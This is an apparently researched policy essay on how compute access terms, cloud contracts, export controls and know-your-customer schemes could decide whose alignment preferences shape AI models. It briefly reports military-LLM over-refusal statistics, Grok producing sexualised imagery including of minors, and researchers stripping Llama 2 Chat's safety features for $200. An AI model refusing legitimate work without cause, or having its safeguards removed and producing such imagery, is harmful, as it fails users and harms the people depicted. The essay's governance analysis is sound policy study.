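# How compute access terms affect whose alignment preferences prevail in AI

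## What compute access terms are and how they could shape AI values

In June 2026 Reflection AI, an American startup that hopes to compete with the leading AI laboratories, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month to use Nvidia chips in its Colossus 2 data centre. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), the agreement runs through 2029, but after the first three months either company can end it on 90 days' notice.

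Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute access term is any rule, in a contract or in law, on who may use that power, for what, in what order and on what conditions. The 90-day exit is one such term, and a government's ban on selling chips to a particular country is another. Access terms matter most to companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), because those models need more compute than most developers own. A supplier that can refuse a developer, set conditions or serve a competitor first may gain some influence over the behaviour of widely used AI systems, though how much influence, and whether suppliers use it this way, are empirical questions.

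### What training takes

Reflection's first model, Beam, gives an idea of how much compute training takes. According to company figures reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026), Reflection pretrained Beam, or trained it to predict text, in under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Four weeks of reinforcement learning followed on 10,500 chips, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and training reinforced what worked. Together, the two stages took roughly 11 million chip-hours, or nearly 1,300 years on a single chip. Beam is not at the frontier. *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) places freely available models in general behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and training a frontier model presumably takes more compute.

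The chips also have to work as one machine. With current techniques, large training runs need chips in the same physical place, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries. A fault in one part can hold up the rest. Deutscher reports that Beam's cluster hit 71 errors during training and that Reflection wrote software that got it running again in a median of eight minutes.

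Not every large cluster is suitable for training, either. Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site with over 220,000 chips, mixes several chip types. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that this is why SpaceX could not use the site to train its own model, Grok, and leased it to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for inference (running a finished model for users). A developer can therefore gain or lose a very large number of chips without changing what it can train.

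### Who can refuse whom

The supply chain usually has three links. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells chips to a cloud provider, which houses, powers and cools them and rents them out. The largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers, and newer ones that specialise in AI chips are called neoclouds. The developer at the end of the chain normally has remote access, meaning it uses the chips over a network, often from another country.

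A chip maker can refuse to sell, or can fill one buyer's order before another's, but it loses most of its influence after the sale. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its new owner does with it. Any conditions therefore have to be negotiated before the sale. They cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, that the United States should allow sales of its most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards.

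A cloud provider is better placed because it keeps the hardware. It can limit or cut off a customer's access at any point, and because it bills by use, it knows roughly how much compute each customer consumes. Governments can intervene in both chip sales and cloud services. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. A government can also impose legal obligations on cloud providers.

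Developers can also restrict how their customers use their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it barred other developers from using the model to build competing language models. The newsletter issue *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* criticised this restriction.

Companies often occupy more than one link. Heim and colleagues note that some AI firms run their own data centres. No cloud provider can turn these firms away, though a chip maker or a government still could. SpaceX bought Nvidia chips that it now rents to Reflection, one of its competitors. Nvidia has also invested $800 million in Reflection.

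### Whose idea of good behaviour

Alignment preferences are a person's or organisation's views on how an AI system should behave, what it should refuse, and how safe it must be before anyone uses it. A developer trains its own preferences into its models. In describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) calls the balance between refusing and helping a key technical challenge, and wants helpful answers that comply with "our safety policies and standards", which would differ at another company.

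Developers can disagree about whether a model should answer military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often 31 public models and 3 military ones decline to answer such questions, and found outright refusal rates as high as 98.2%. The developer of a public chatbot could defend a high rate because the chatbot cannot tell whether a user is a soldier. The researchers consider it a fault and want closed military models that refuse nothing. Two equally capable models could therefore give a user opposite responses, and each developer would consider its own model well behaved.

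Refusals of this kind largely reflect developers' choices rather than limits on a model's abilities. For example, Fable 5 is a version of another Anthropic model, Mythos, with added guardrails against uses such as hacking and bioweapons. Developers also differ in what they consider fit to release. Over nine days in early 2026, Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women, along with imagery of minors. Euronews (2026) reports that regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations.

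### Exclusion, conditions and priority

An access term can shut a developer out, attach a condition to its access, or put another developer ahead of it.

A developer shut out of every suitable cluster cannot train a frontier model, so it cannot spread its alignment preferences through one of its own. But one supplier's refusal rarely shuts a developer out completely. Anthropic signed a $10 billion computing agreement with Volta Infra, then a seven-month-old startup. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes such deals as closer to hedging than to ordinary purchasing. A company that loses one of several suppliers faces delay and expense but can probably keep training. Full exclusion would require a dominant supplier, several suppliers acting together, or a government whose rules bind them all.

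Conditions let a developer keep operating but require something of it. In May 2026, just after SpaceX had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said publicly that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in actions that harm humanity. The press release did not mention this clause, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contains it. If the clause does bind Anthropic, it is a safety condition, an access term that requires something of the model or its developer rather than testing the customer's identity or nationality. It would be a strange safety condition, because it does not give the developer anything definite to do, as testing, reporting and security requirements do. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk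 alone would decide what counts as harm.

A compute owner can also favor some AI systems over others through priority, without refusing any customer. In the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it could use its compute for its own products, including Grok 5, then in training at Colossus 2, while renting "select compute capacity" to others. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for some of that capacity. SpaceX therefore decides how much of its hardware serves Grok and how much serves Claude, two systems whose makers hold quite different views on what a model should refuse.

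A supplier's power to decide which customers get compute first matters more when compute is scarce. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes firms that used to resell rented capacity but have begun to buy hardware as it has become harder to rent enough. Yet brokers told the same outlet, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, that some startups are quietly trying to offload servers. If customers can get the same chips from companies with too many, a supplier's decision about who comes first has little effect on them.

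### Choosing developers is different from making them safer

An access term can change which developers train frontier models and how safely a given developer trains them. People often confuse these two effects and can easily take an argument for one as an argument for the other.

A rule that bars customers by nationality changes who trains AI models but doesn't directly affect how they train them. It can cut off a careful laboratory in a barred country while leaving a careless one elsewhere with its chips. A rule that requires every customer to have outsiders test its model before release at first adds testing without changing who the developers are. It starts to select among them only if some cannot afford the tests or refuse to take them.

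Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to companies "taking the right steps" to ensure that AI is good for humanity. SpaceX would then be selecting customers on safety grounds, by its own judgment. The terms of the Reflection agreement reported by Axios cover hardware, price, duration and exit, but not safety. Reflection did put Beam through a final round of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before releasing it, though the reported terms did not require this.

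The effects also differ in breadth. A safety condition affects only the behavior it covers, so two developers could pass the same test on bioweapons and still train their models to respond quite differently about war, sex or politics. Selecting which developers get compute has a much broader effect, because those developers bring their views on everything to training, including matters the supplier never considered. A supplier with no interest in AI values could therefore influence them considerably just by deciding whom to serve.

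Open-weight models weaken the connection. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and often modify them, so the preferences users encounter may differ from those of whoever paid for the training. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection released the weights of one such model, Beam, on 16 October 2026.

### Policies, identity checks, allocation and arbitrage

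An acceptable-use policy is the part of a cloud contract that lists what customers may not do and lets the provider suspend those who do it. It is the most obvious place for a private safety condition, but providers cannot detect everything they can forbid. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell a large training run from other work and measure its size, but that without direct access to the customer's code and data, they could not verify what data went into it or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

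A know-your-customer (KYC) rule is a duty, borrowed from banking, to verify who a customer is and who controls it. Any rule that excludes customers depends on this information, but a KYC rule by itself excludes nobody and makes no model safer. Egan and Heim would apply it only to customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, so that it would cover frontier training but not ordinary cloud users.

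Allocation is the division of compute among those who want it. Price, an early contract, a shareholding or the supplier's own needs may determine who gets how much. These factors have nothing to do with safety, but the outcome can still favour one developer's preferences over another's.

Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving an activity to a country whose rules permit it. It can be lawful, unlike smuggling chips or lying about who the customer is. Remote access makes it easier, because a developer can use chips in another country without moving its staff. Sometimes the home country's own law has a gap. In early November 2026, American law did not stop cloud providers from selling compute to Chinese companies, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*.

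### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show that controlling compute would be a workable way to shape AI values under certain assumptions, and where it should fail, but not whether anyone has used it that way. Contracts and cloud policies record the rights a supplier has reserved, which may be far more than it uses. Similarly, legal rules record what a government requires on paper. Allocation records, which show who rented how many chips and when, are closer to a record of what suppliers do, but a developer that went without chips may simply have been outbid.

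Cases in which a supplier or government cut off access, or threatened to, are the most direct evidence of how they use their power over compute. These cases are a skewed sample, because a supplier that gets its way privately leaves no public record. Technical studies help show whether a provider could detect a breach of its terms. Reports of evasion can prove that the terms can be evaded, but they seldom show how much compute is obtained that way, because successful evaders have strong reasons to keep quiet.

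Effects on the models themselves are the hardest to determine, because this requires a comparison with what developers would have built under other terms, and the available comparisons are poor. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is subject to American limits on chip sales to China, while Reflection is not. Yet in Reflection's own table, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agent tasks on a command line, and Reflection's Beam scores 80.1. This doesn't prove that the limits have no effect, because the companies differ in too many other ways and Moonshot might have done better with more chips. But it is evidence against assuming that the developer with freer access to compute will build the stronger model.

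## The theoretical case for and against governing AI through compute suppliers

Outsiders who want to influence how developers train AI need control over something the developers cannot do without. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case that this should be compute. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and rates each on four properties. It rates compute high on all four and the others high on none.

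### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

Compute is detectable because large clusters of chips are housed in data centres that are easy to spot. The largest cover several football fields and can draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two customers cannot use the same processing time. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold once someone has published them, because copying costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

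Compute, unlike inputs such as talent, is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Very few firms make the hardware, too. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML produced.

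Concentration is greatest among chip makers and lower among the companies that rent chips out. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market, which leaves room for neoclouds and newcomers such as SpaceX. A government with authority over the chip makers therefore has much more leverage than any single cloud provider.

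Sastry and colleagues think that control of compute could give policymakers visibility into who is developing what, the means to enforce rules, and influence over which AI systems get built, when and by whom (allocation). Allocation bears most directly on whose alignment preferences prevail. The co-authors disagree about which specific measures would be desirable.

They want governments to regulate training as well as use because a finished model is much harder to control, since it can be stolen and run on relatively little hardware. They compare AI training to uranium enrichment, a difficult and expensive step that inspectors can monitor, but they acknowledge that the analogy fails once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then use the model without training it, whereas someone with a published bomb design would still need enriched uranium.

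More recent work makes this case more cautiously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists much the same properties, then warns that better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, accepts that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre but argues that new training methods may let developers spread the work over many smaller sites. Detection would then depend on developers continuing to prefer one big cluster, and strict rules would give them a reason to switch to smaller sites.

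### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim turn these properties into a procedure. They propose that the American government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on their largest AI customers, in roughly these steps:

1. The Commerce Department sets a threshold in total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and reviewing the figure regularly.
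2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it). It also asks in general terms what the compute is for. A customer that reaches the threshold unchecked loses access.
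4. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. The government can order a provider to suspend a customer, and it penalises providers that neglect the checks.

The penalties are essential, judging by the history of banking. American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring.

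A developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud providers. Heim and colleagues consider this difficult at the frontier. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Egan and Heim also propose that providers share information about customers, although American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

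None of these steps is a safety condition. Egan and Heim suggest that the same checks could confirm that a customer follows safe-development practices and cybersecurity standards, but the government would first have to make those practices and standards mandatory.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues would give compute providers a larger part, with four roles including securer and record keeper. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft, which would also keep a model's safeguards under the control of the company that built them. As record keepers, they would retain basic information on who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer.

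Verifying takes more active work. For example, a developer might state that it is training several small models rather than one large model subject to stricter rules, and the provider would check whether the pattern of compute use fits that claim. How far providers can see this is a technical question. Providers can also enforce rules by refusing a customer, or by slowing or stopping its work. A law could forbid them to supply compute for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

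Providers could also add requirements on AI development to their terms of service and act on breaches without waiting for a regulator, as Heim and colleagues suggest. A provider that did this would be making safety policy for its customers.

Governing AI through compute providers assumes that they are willing to catch their customers breaking rules. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with a stake in the developer it supplies has an unusually strong incentive to collude with that developer on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly limits on such partnerships.

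### When a developer would accept a condition

Even an honest and vigilant supplier cannot make a developer accept a condition if the developer has better options. A small bargaining model, which uses invented numbers and does not come from the literature, illustrates this.

Suppose a supplier requires independent testing before release. The developer can comply, at a cost *c*. It can move to a supplier without this condition, at a cost *s*, which includes losses from delay and the work of adapting its software. Or it can stay and ignore the condition. If the supplier catches violations with probability *p*, and getting caught costs the developer *L*, then ignoring the condition costs *p* × *L* on average. A developer that minimizes cost will stay and comply only if *c* is lower than both *s* and *p* × *L*.

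Let *c* be $50 million, *s* $200 million and *L* $300 million. The table shows the cost of each option in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Comply | Leave | Cheat | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier catches 10% of breaches | 50 | 200 | 30 | Stays and cheats |
| Supplier catches 30% of breaches | 50 | 200 | 90 | Complies |
| As above, but a rival cuts the cost of moving to 20 | 50 | 20 | 90 | Leaves |
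| As above, but the rival has the same condition | 50 | 70 | 90 | Complies |

With these numbers, complying is cheaper than cheating if the supplier catches more than one breach in six. Cheating may also be expensive in itself. Heim and colleagues point out that disguising a training run wastes compute. If the disguise cost $25 million, cheating would cost $55 million even with a 10% chance of getting caught, and the developer would comply.

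Scarcity strengthens the supplier's position. When no other supplier has suitable chips, a developer that leaves could go a year without training, so *s* is very high. The supplier can then demand more, up to the point where training is no longer worthwhile and the condition in effect shuts the developer out.

Competition has the opposite effect and may weaken a condition, because spare capacity at other suppliers makes it cheaper for a customer to leave and less risky to stay and cheat. The risk falls because the worst a supplier can usually do to a cheating customer is end the contract, and *L* is then mostly the cost of finding chips elsewhere.

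Common rules take away the benefit of leaving, as the last row of the table shows, because the developer would pay for testing wherever it went. But they don't deter cheating. If every supplier set the same condition and each caught only 10% of breaches, the developer would stay and cheat. Common rules also apply only within the country that sets them. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that oversee their compute providers. This would leave a developer with fewer places to go, but only while the club's members make the best chips.

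The model leaves out the supplier's own interests. A supplier that earns as much from one customer as SpaceX does from Reflection may never ask for a condition that could drive that customer away.

It also treats *c* as a fixed sum, when some conditions are much more expensive to meet than others. Outside testing takes money and time. Making a model answer political questions differently would change the product and might drive away users and staff. Suppliers should therefore find it easier to get a developer to accept testing or improve security than to change its alignment preferences. A supplier that wanted AI with different values would probably do better to provide its chips to a different developer.

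### Private conditions and legitimacy

Nobody elected cloud companies to decide what AI models should refuse. A developer that loses access over a private safety rule may get no hearing, published reasons or appeal beyond what its contract provides. Sastry and colleagues compare this power to social media companies' control over speech on their platforms. In 2024 they saw no sign that compute providers were using it for political or ideological purposes, but thought providers might one day. Musk's claim that SpaceX could take back Anthropic's compute shows how a provider might do so.

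Heim and colleagues answer that providers would mostly be carrying out public rules. Airlines already check passengers' identities and banks report suspicious payments, and few people think this makes them illegitimate lawmakers. Sastry and colleagues would add public consultation on the rules, judicial review and inspectors within the regulator. This is a good answer where a legislature has written the condition, but it does not justify conditions that a provider writes itself.

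Such a provider could appeal to freedom of contract and argue that no company should have to sell to a customer it considers dangerous. That argument is persuasive when the customer can easily buy compute elsewhere, but in the bargaining model such a customer will reject a burdensome safety condition. If the customer has no other supplier, the condition is effective, but the provider then resembles a private regulator and freedom of contract is a much weaker defence.

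### Whether infrastructure should be neutral

Ramzanali would take most of this discretion away from cloud providers. The proposed federal law would require them to accept all customers and to give similar customers the same access, prices and quality of service for any "lawful and reasonable use". The United States imposed comparable duties on railways in 1887 and on telecommunications companies in 1934.

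The case for neutrality is strong in AI because the biggest cloud companies supply, compete with and invest in the developers that depend on them. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this with the dot-com boom, when internet startups and the telecommunications companies that carried their traffic were in separate sectors. A cloud company with its own chatbot could use a safety condition as a pretext for holding back a rival, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the safety concern was sincere. Ramzanali would go further and bar cloud infrastructure companies from sharing an owner with AI model businesses.

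Neutrality would still allow some conditions. Ramzanali's own proposal includes a know-your-customer duty, and if the law required all frontier developers to test their models, a neutral provider could apply that rule to everyone. But it could not go beyond the law. If the law did not require safety testing, the provider would presumably have to serve a developer that skipped it altogether, unless a court decided that this was not a "reasonable" use. How much this matters depends largely on whether one expects governments to act before the harm occurs.

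Separating cloud companies from AI developers might also make oversight more reliable, since a provider with no stake in its customer has less reason to overlook a breach. Heim and colleagues suggest similar restrictions. But Ramzanali's rules exempt companies that use only their own data centres, so the developers hardest to influence through compute would remain hard to influence.

### Power in a few hands

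Moving decisions from companies to governments creates a different danger, because a government that decides who may train frontier models could favour developers whose models suit its politics. Under the club approach, it could impose its conditions on every country that wants advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that central control over compute could help governments suppress dissent, and that powerful companies could capture the regulator. Even well-meant rules may favour incumbents. Heim and colleagues expect that compliance costs could keep smaller providers out of the market and give hyperscalers more power.

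Sastry and colleagues reply that the controls should be narrow. They estimate that AI data-centre chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so rules for large clusters of them would not affect ordinary computing. They would also limit what regulators can ask for, review thresholds at least once a year, and reserve these controls for harms so large that nobody could pay compensation for them afterwards. These limits would do a lot to protect ordinary users' privacy but less to protect political pluralism among AI models, because there are so few frontier developers that even a narrow rule could cover them all.

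Another reply is that the organisations with the most compute already have this power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they already set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated. It suggests that a provider that enforces export controls for a state could, under different governance, monitor a shared public pool of compute. That would let a wider range of people choose what to train, but institutions able to run such a pool at frontier scale would have to be created first.

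Some analysts doubt that the concentration will last. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, found signs that competition could be intense and lasting, though some chokepoints remained. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further compute controls would give America's adversaries more reason to develop their own computing industry, and that such controls are even less suited to governing domestic developers. If either view is right, there is less reason to fear a compute monopoly, but compute is also less useful for imposing safety conditions.

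### Thresholds as a proxy for risk

Most of these schemes apply only above a certain amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. European and American policymakers set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, respectively, without explaining why they picked those figures. Small models often beat much larger ones: Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. The rules also leave it unclear which operations count, so developers can exploit loopholes. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

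Some of these objections have grown stronger since. Developers can now improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one above it, although an older model can make good use of only a limited amount of extra computation. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls thresholds an unstable substitute for defining and testing the use of AI in weapons. Fixed thresholds also cover more and more models. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26.

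Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure and want to use it only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats tests of a model's capabilities as a supplement to thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly favours using compute to decide which models to evaluate, then using the evaluations to decide the rules for deployment. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves, and if the rule only requires a model to be registered, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

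This defence works for light conditions such as registration or identity checks, but it is much less convincing when crossing the threshold means losing access to compute. The two sides are also closer than they seem. Egan and Heim want their threshold to change over time, and Hooker recommends one that adjusts automatically and is combined with other measures of performance.

Sastry and colleagues add that efficiency gains affect old capabilities more than new ones. Matching last year's best model takes less compute over time, but as long as larger scale keeps improving models, building next year's best model will take more compute than ever, and only a few developers will manage it. Compute suppliers could therefore keep some influence over frontier models while losing it over less capable ones.

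Compute suppliers would have much less influence over a model's values after its release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Adding new skills can take far more, as it did for Reflection's Beam, but removing a model's refusals takes little. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. A threshold meant for frontier training would not catch a job that small.

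## What cloud policies and supply contracts say

Cloud providers could use their acceptable-use policies to impose safety conditions on every AI developer they serve, but the policies that cover ordinary chip rental contain almost none. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last updated its general policy in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Its six bans cover illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam. A developer could train a frontier model on Amazon's chips without any safety testing and still comply with the policy.

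### Standard terms for renting chips

The *Acceptable Use Policy* of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, dates from September 2021. It is longer and leaves more to the provider's discretion. It covers activity that would harm CoreWeave's reputation, and CoreWeave can act against uses that the policy doesn't specifically describe. If CoreWeave wanted to drop the developer of a notorious model, it could probably find grounds in this policy. It wouldn't have to show that the developer meant harm, because it can also suspend customers for unintentional violations. Under its *Terms of Service*, CoreWeave can also suspend a customer's reserved capacity as soon as it discovers a violation.

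CoreWeave singles out one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining, which customers may not do without its written permission. It could just as easily require permission for training runs above a certain size, but it has not done so.

Customers need written consent before they do security or malware research on or with CoreWeave's services. This rule might get in the way of safety work, because developers often test whether a new model can find and exploit software flaws, which arguably counts as security research.

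The table compares these standard terms with the *Master Services Agreements* that CoreWeave negotiated with two large customers, Meta and OpenAI. CoreWeave redacted parts of both contracts before filing them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the answers describe only the published text.

| Terms | Mention AI training? | Require safety tests or reports? | Bar competing models? | Who judges a breach of the use policy | How fast service can stop after one |
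|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, general policy | No | No | No | AWS | No notice period given |
| CoreWeave, standard terms | No | No | No | CoreWeave, in good faith | Immediately |
| CoreWeave with Meta | No | No | No | New York courts, if the two disagree | After notice and time to fix a material breach |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | No | No | No | New York courts, if the two disagree | CoreWeave cannot stop service for this reason |

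Other large providers have differed mainly in how much warning they give. Microsoft has long promised Azure customers reasonable notice of a suspension unless it believes it must act immediately, and Google's standard cloud contract has long given customers 24 hours to correct a breach. Google's general policy, revised in October 2025, opens with bans much like Amazon's.

Unusually, Oracle's standard cloud agreement has long forbidden customers to use its services to build competing products. This matters little to AI laboratories because Oracle mostly sells databases and business software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models, so the same restriction in their terms could shut out most of their AI customers.

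The ban on illegal activity may be the most important item on these lists, because it could turn public safety rules into access terms. If a legislature required developers to test their frontier models, a developer that trained one on Amazon's chips without testing it would arguably be using AWS illegally, and AWS could cut the developer off without changing its policy.

Something similar already happens in China. AWS's *Acceptable Use Policy for Amazon Web Services (Ningxia Region)* covers data centres that a Chinese partner company operates. It repeats the six bans and also bans anything that Chinese law prohibits. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so the added ban makes the government's view of how a chatbot should behave part of AWS's terms.

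Providers could also add their own safety conditions quickly. AWS and CoreWeave can both change their policies by posting a new version online, and an AWS customer accepts the latest version by continuing to use the service. Neither company has changed its policy since 2021, throughout the AI boom, which suggests that they have little wish to regulate how their customers train models.

### Rules for chips and rules for models

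Companies have much more detailed rules for the AI models they offer. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a review of ten leading model developers, all of which published lists of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

These rules are easy to confuse with access terms because the same company may sell both computing power and models, as Amazon does when it rents out chips and sells access to finished models. When Anthropic barred other developers from using Fable 5 to build competing language models, it restricted what they could do with Claude's answers. A developer that rents only chips and trains on its own data is free to compete with Anthropic, even if those chips are in the same building as the ones that run Claude.

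Policies for raw compute affect a model's behaviour in extreme cases. CoreWeave bans the distribution of sexual images without the consent of the people they depict, and it holds customers responsible for what their users do. If Grok had been running on CoreWeave under its standard terms in early 2026, when it produced sexualised images of women on a huge scale, CoreWeave could well have had grounds to suspend it.

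Developers mostly agree about the worst content but disagree about matters such as military questions, political opinions and how cautious a model should be with medical or legal advice. Standard compute terms leave almost all of those matters to the customer.

### What large customers negotiate

Frontier developers spend enough to negotiate their own contracts, and the OpenAI contract shows how much a customer can get. Sam Altman signed it for OpenAI in May 2025. It allows CoreWeave to suspend service in the following cases:

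- to comply with a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires it;
- to comply with a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave;
- for outages that both companies have agreed to;
- because of events beyond its control, such as a natural disaster;
- if OpenAI fails to pay a bill that it doesn't dispute.

If OpenAI breaks the acceptable-use policy, or even uses the chips unlawfully, CoreWeave cannot end the contract for that reason. It can only make OpenAI cover the cost of claims that other people bring against CoreWeave as a result. The contract's general cap on damages doesn't apply to these claims, so a serious breach could still be expensive. In the bargaining model, a supplier's threat depends on *L*, what the developer loses if caught. Here *L* doesn't include the loss of compute, which was supposed to make cloud providers powerful.

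CoreWeave also agreed not to access OpenAI's data unless the law compels it to. It may collect only operating statistics, such as uptime and how much of the capacity is in use, and these must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data. CoreWeave might notice a very large training run from these statistics, but it would not learn which behaviour the run was meant to train.

CoreWeave also couldn't easily add a safety rule later. The contract attaches its own copy of the use policy, so a new version on CoreWeave's website presumably wouldn't bind OpenAI. OpenAI also negotiated the right to do security research without the consent that standard customers need, as long as it gives CoreWeave the results of any tests of CoreWeave's systems.

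If a regulator with authority over CoreWeave ordered it to halt a training run, CoreWeave could comply without breaching this contract, although it would have to restore service as soon as possible. Heim and colleagues' idea that a cloud provider could enforce public rules is compatible with the contract. Their other suggestion, that providers could write requirements on AI development into their own terms and act on breaches, would not work against OpenAI under it.

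Meta accepted terms much more favourable to the provider. Violating the use policy counts as a breach of contract, and CoreWeave can terminate if Meta fails to fix a material breach in time. Meta would then owe the remaining fees for the full term, minus whatever CoreWeave earned by reselling the capacity. CoreWeave can also suspend service at its sole discretion to protect its network. Meta may have accepted these terms because it has large data centres of its own and would lose less if CoreWeave cut it off.

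The same provider can suspend a small customer immediately for harming its reputation, but it must give Meta time to correct a breach and cannot remove OpenAI over its use policy. At least in these contracts, the provider has the least control over the customers for whom that control would matter most to frontier AI. A startup on standard terms has far less protection, and its survival could affect which companies train the next generation of frontier models.

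### When the cloud provider is also an investor

Cloud companies can gain influence over a developer by investing in it. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, some rights to a share of revenue, and various rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

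The FTC staff thought these terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, give cloud companies sensitive information about the developer, and affect other developers' access to compute and talent. Their study was about competition, so it doesn't establish whether any investor tried to change how a model behaves. But a right to be consulted at least gives an investor a chance to object to a developer's plans, which an ordinary cloud provider doesn't have.

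Exclusivity has weakened since then. Microsoft used to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Days after the FTC study came out, the companies replaced this with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any new business before taking it elsewhere. OpenAI signed its contract with CoreWeave less than four months later. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

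OpenAI's freedom to choose other suppliers did not immediately make it independent of Microsoft, because it could not quickly replace so large a supplier. According to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft.

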